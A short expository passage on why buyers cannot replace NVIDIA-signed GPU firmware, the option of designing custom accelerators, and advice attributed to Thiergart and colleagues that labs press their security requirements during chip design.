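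Buyers cannot replace GPU firmware with their own because it needs NVIDIA's signature. Replacing everything the vendor supplies would mean designing a new accelerator, as Google and Amazon have done. That takes years and is realistic only for the largest companies, which usually still need outside manufacturers to make the chips. Other buyers can try to influence the next generation of GPUs. Thiergart and colleagues advise labs to present their security requirements while the manufacturer is still designing a chip, and a lab that wants its own signature check on firmware would have to ask for it then.
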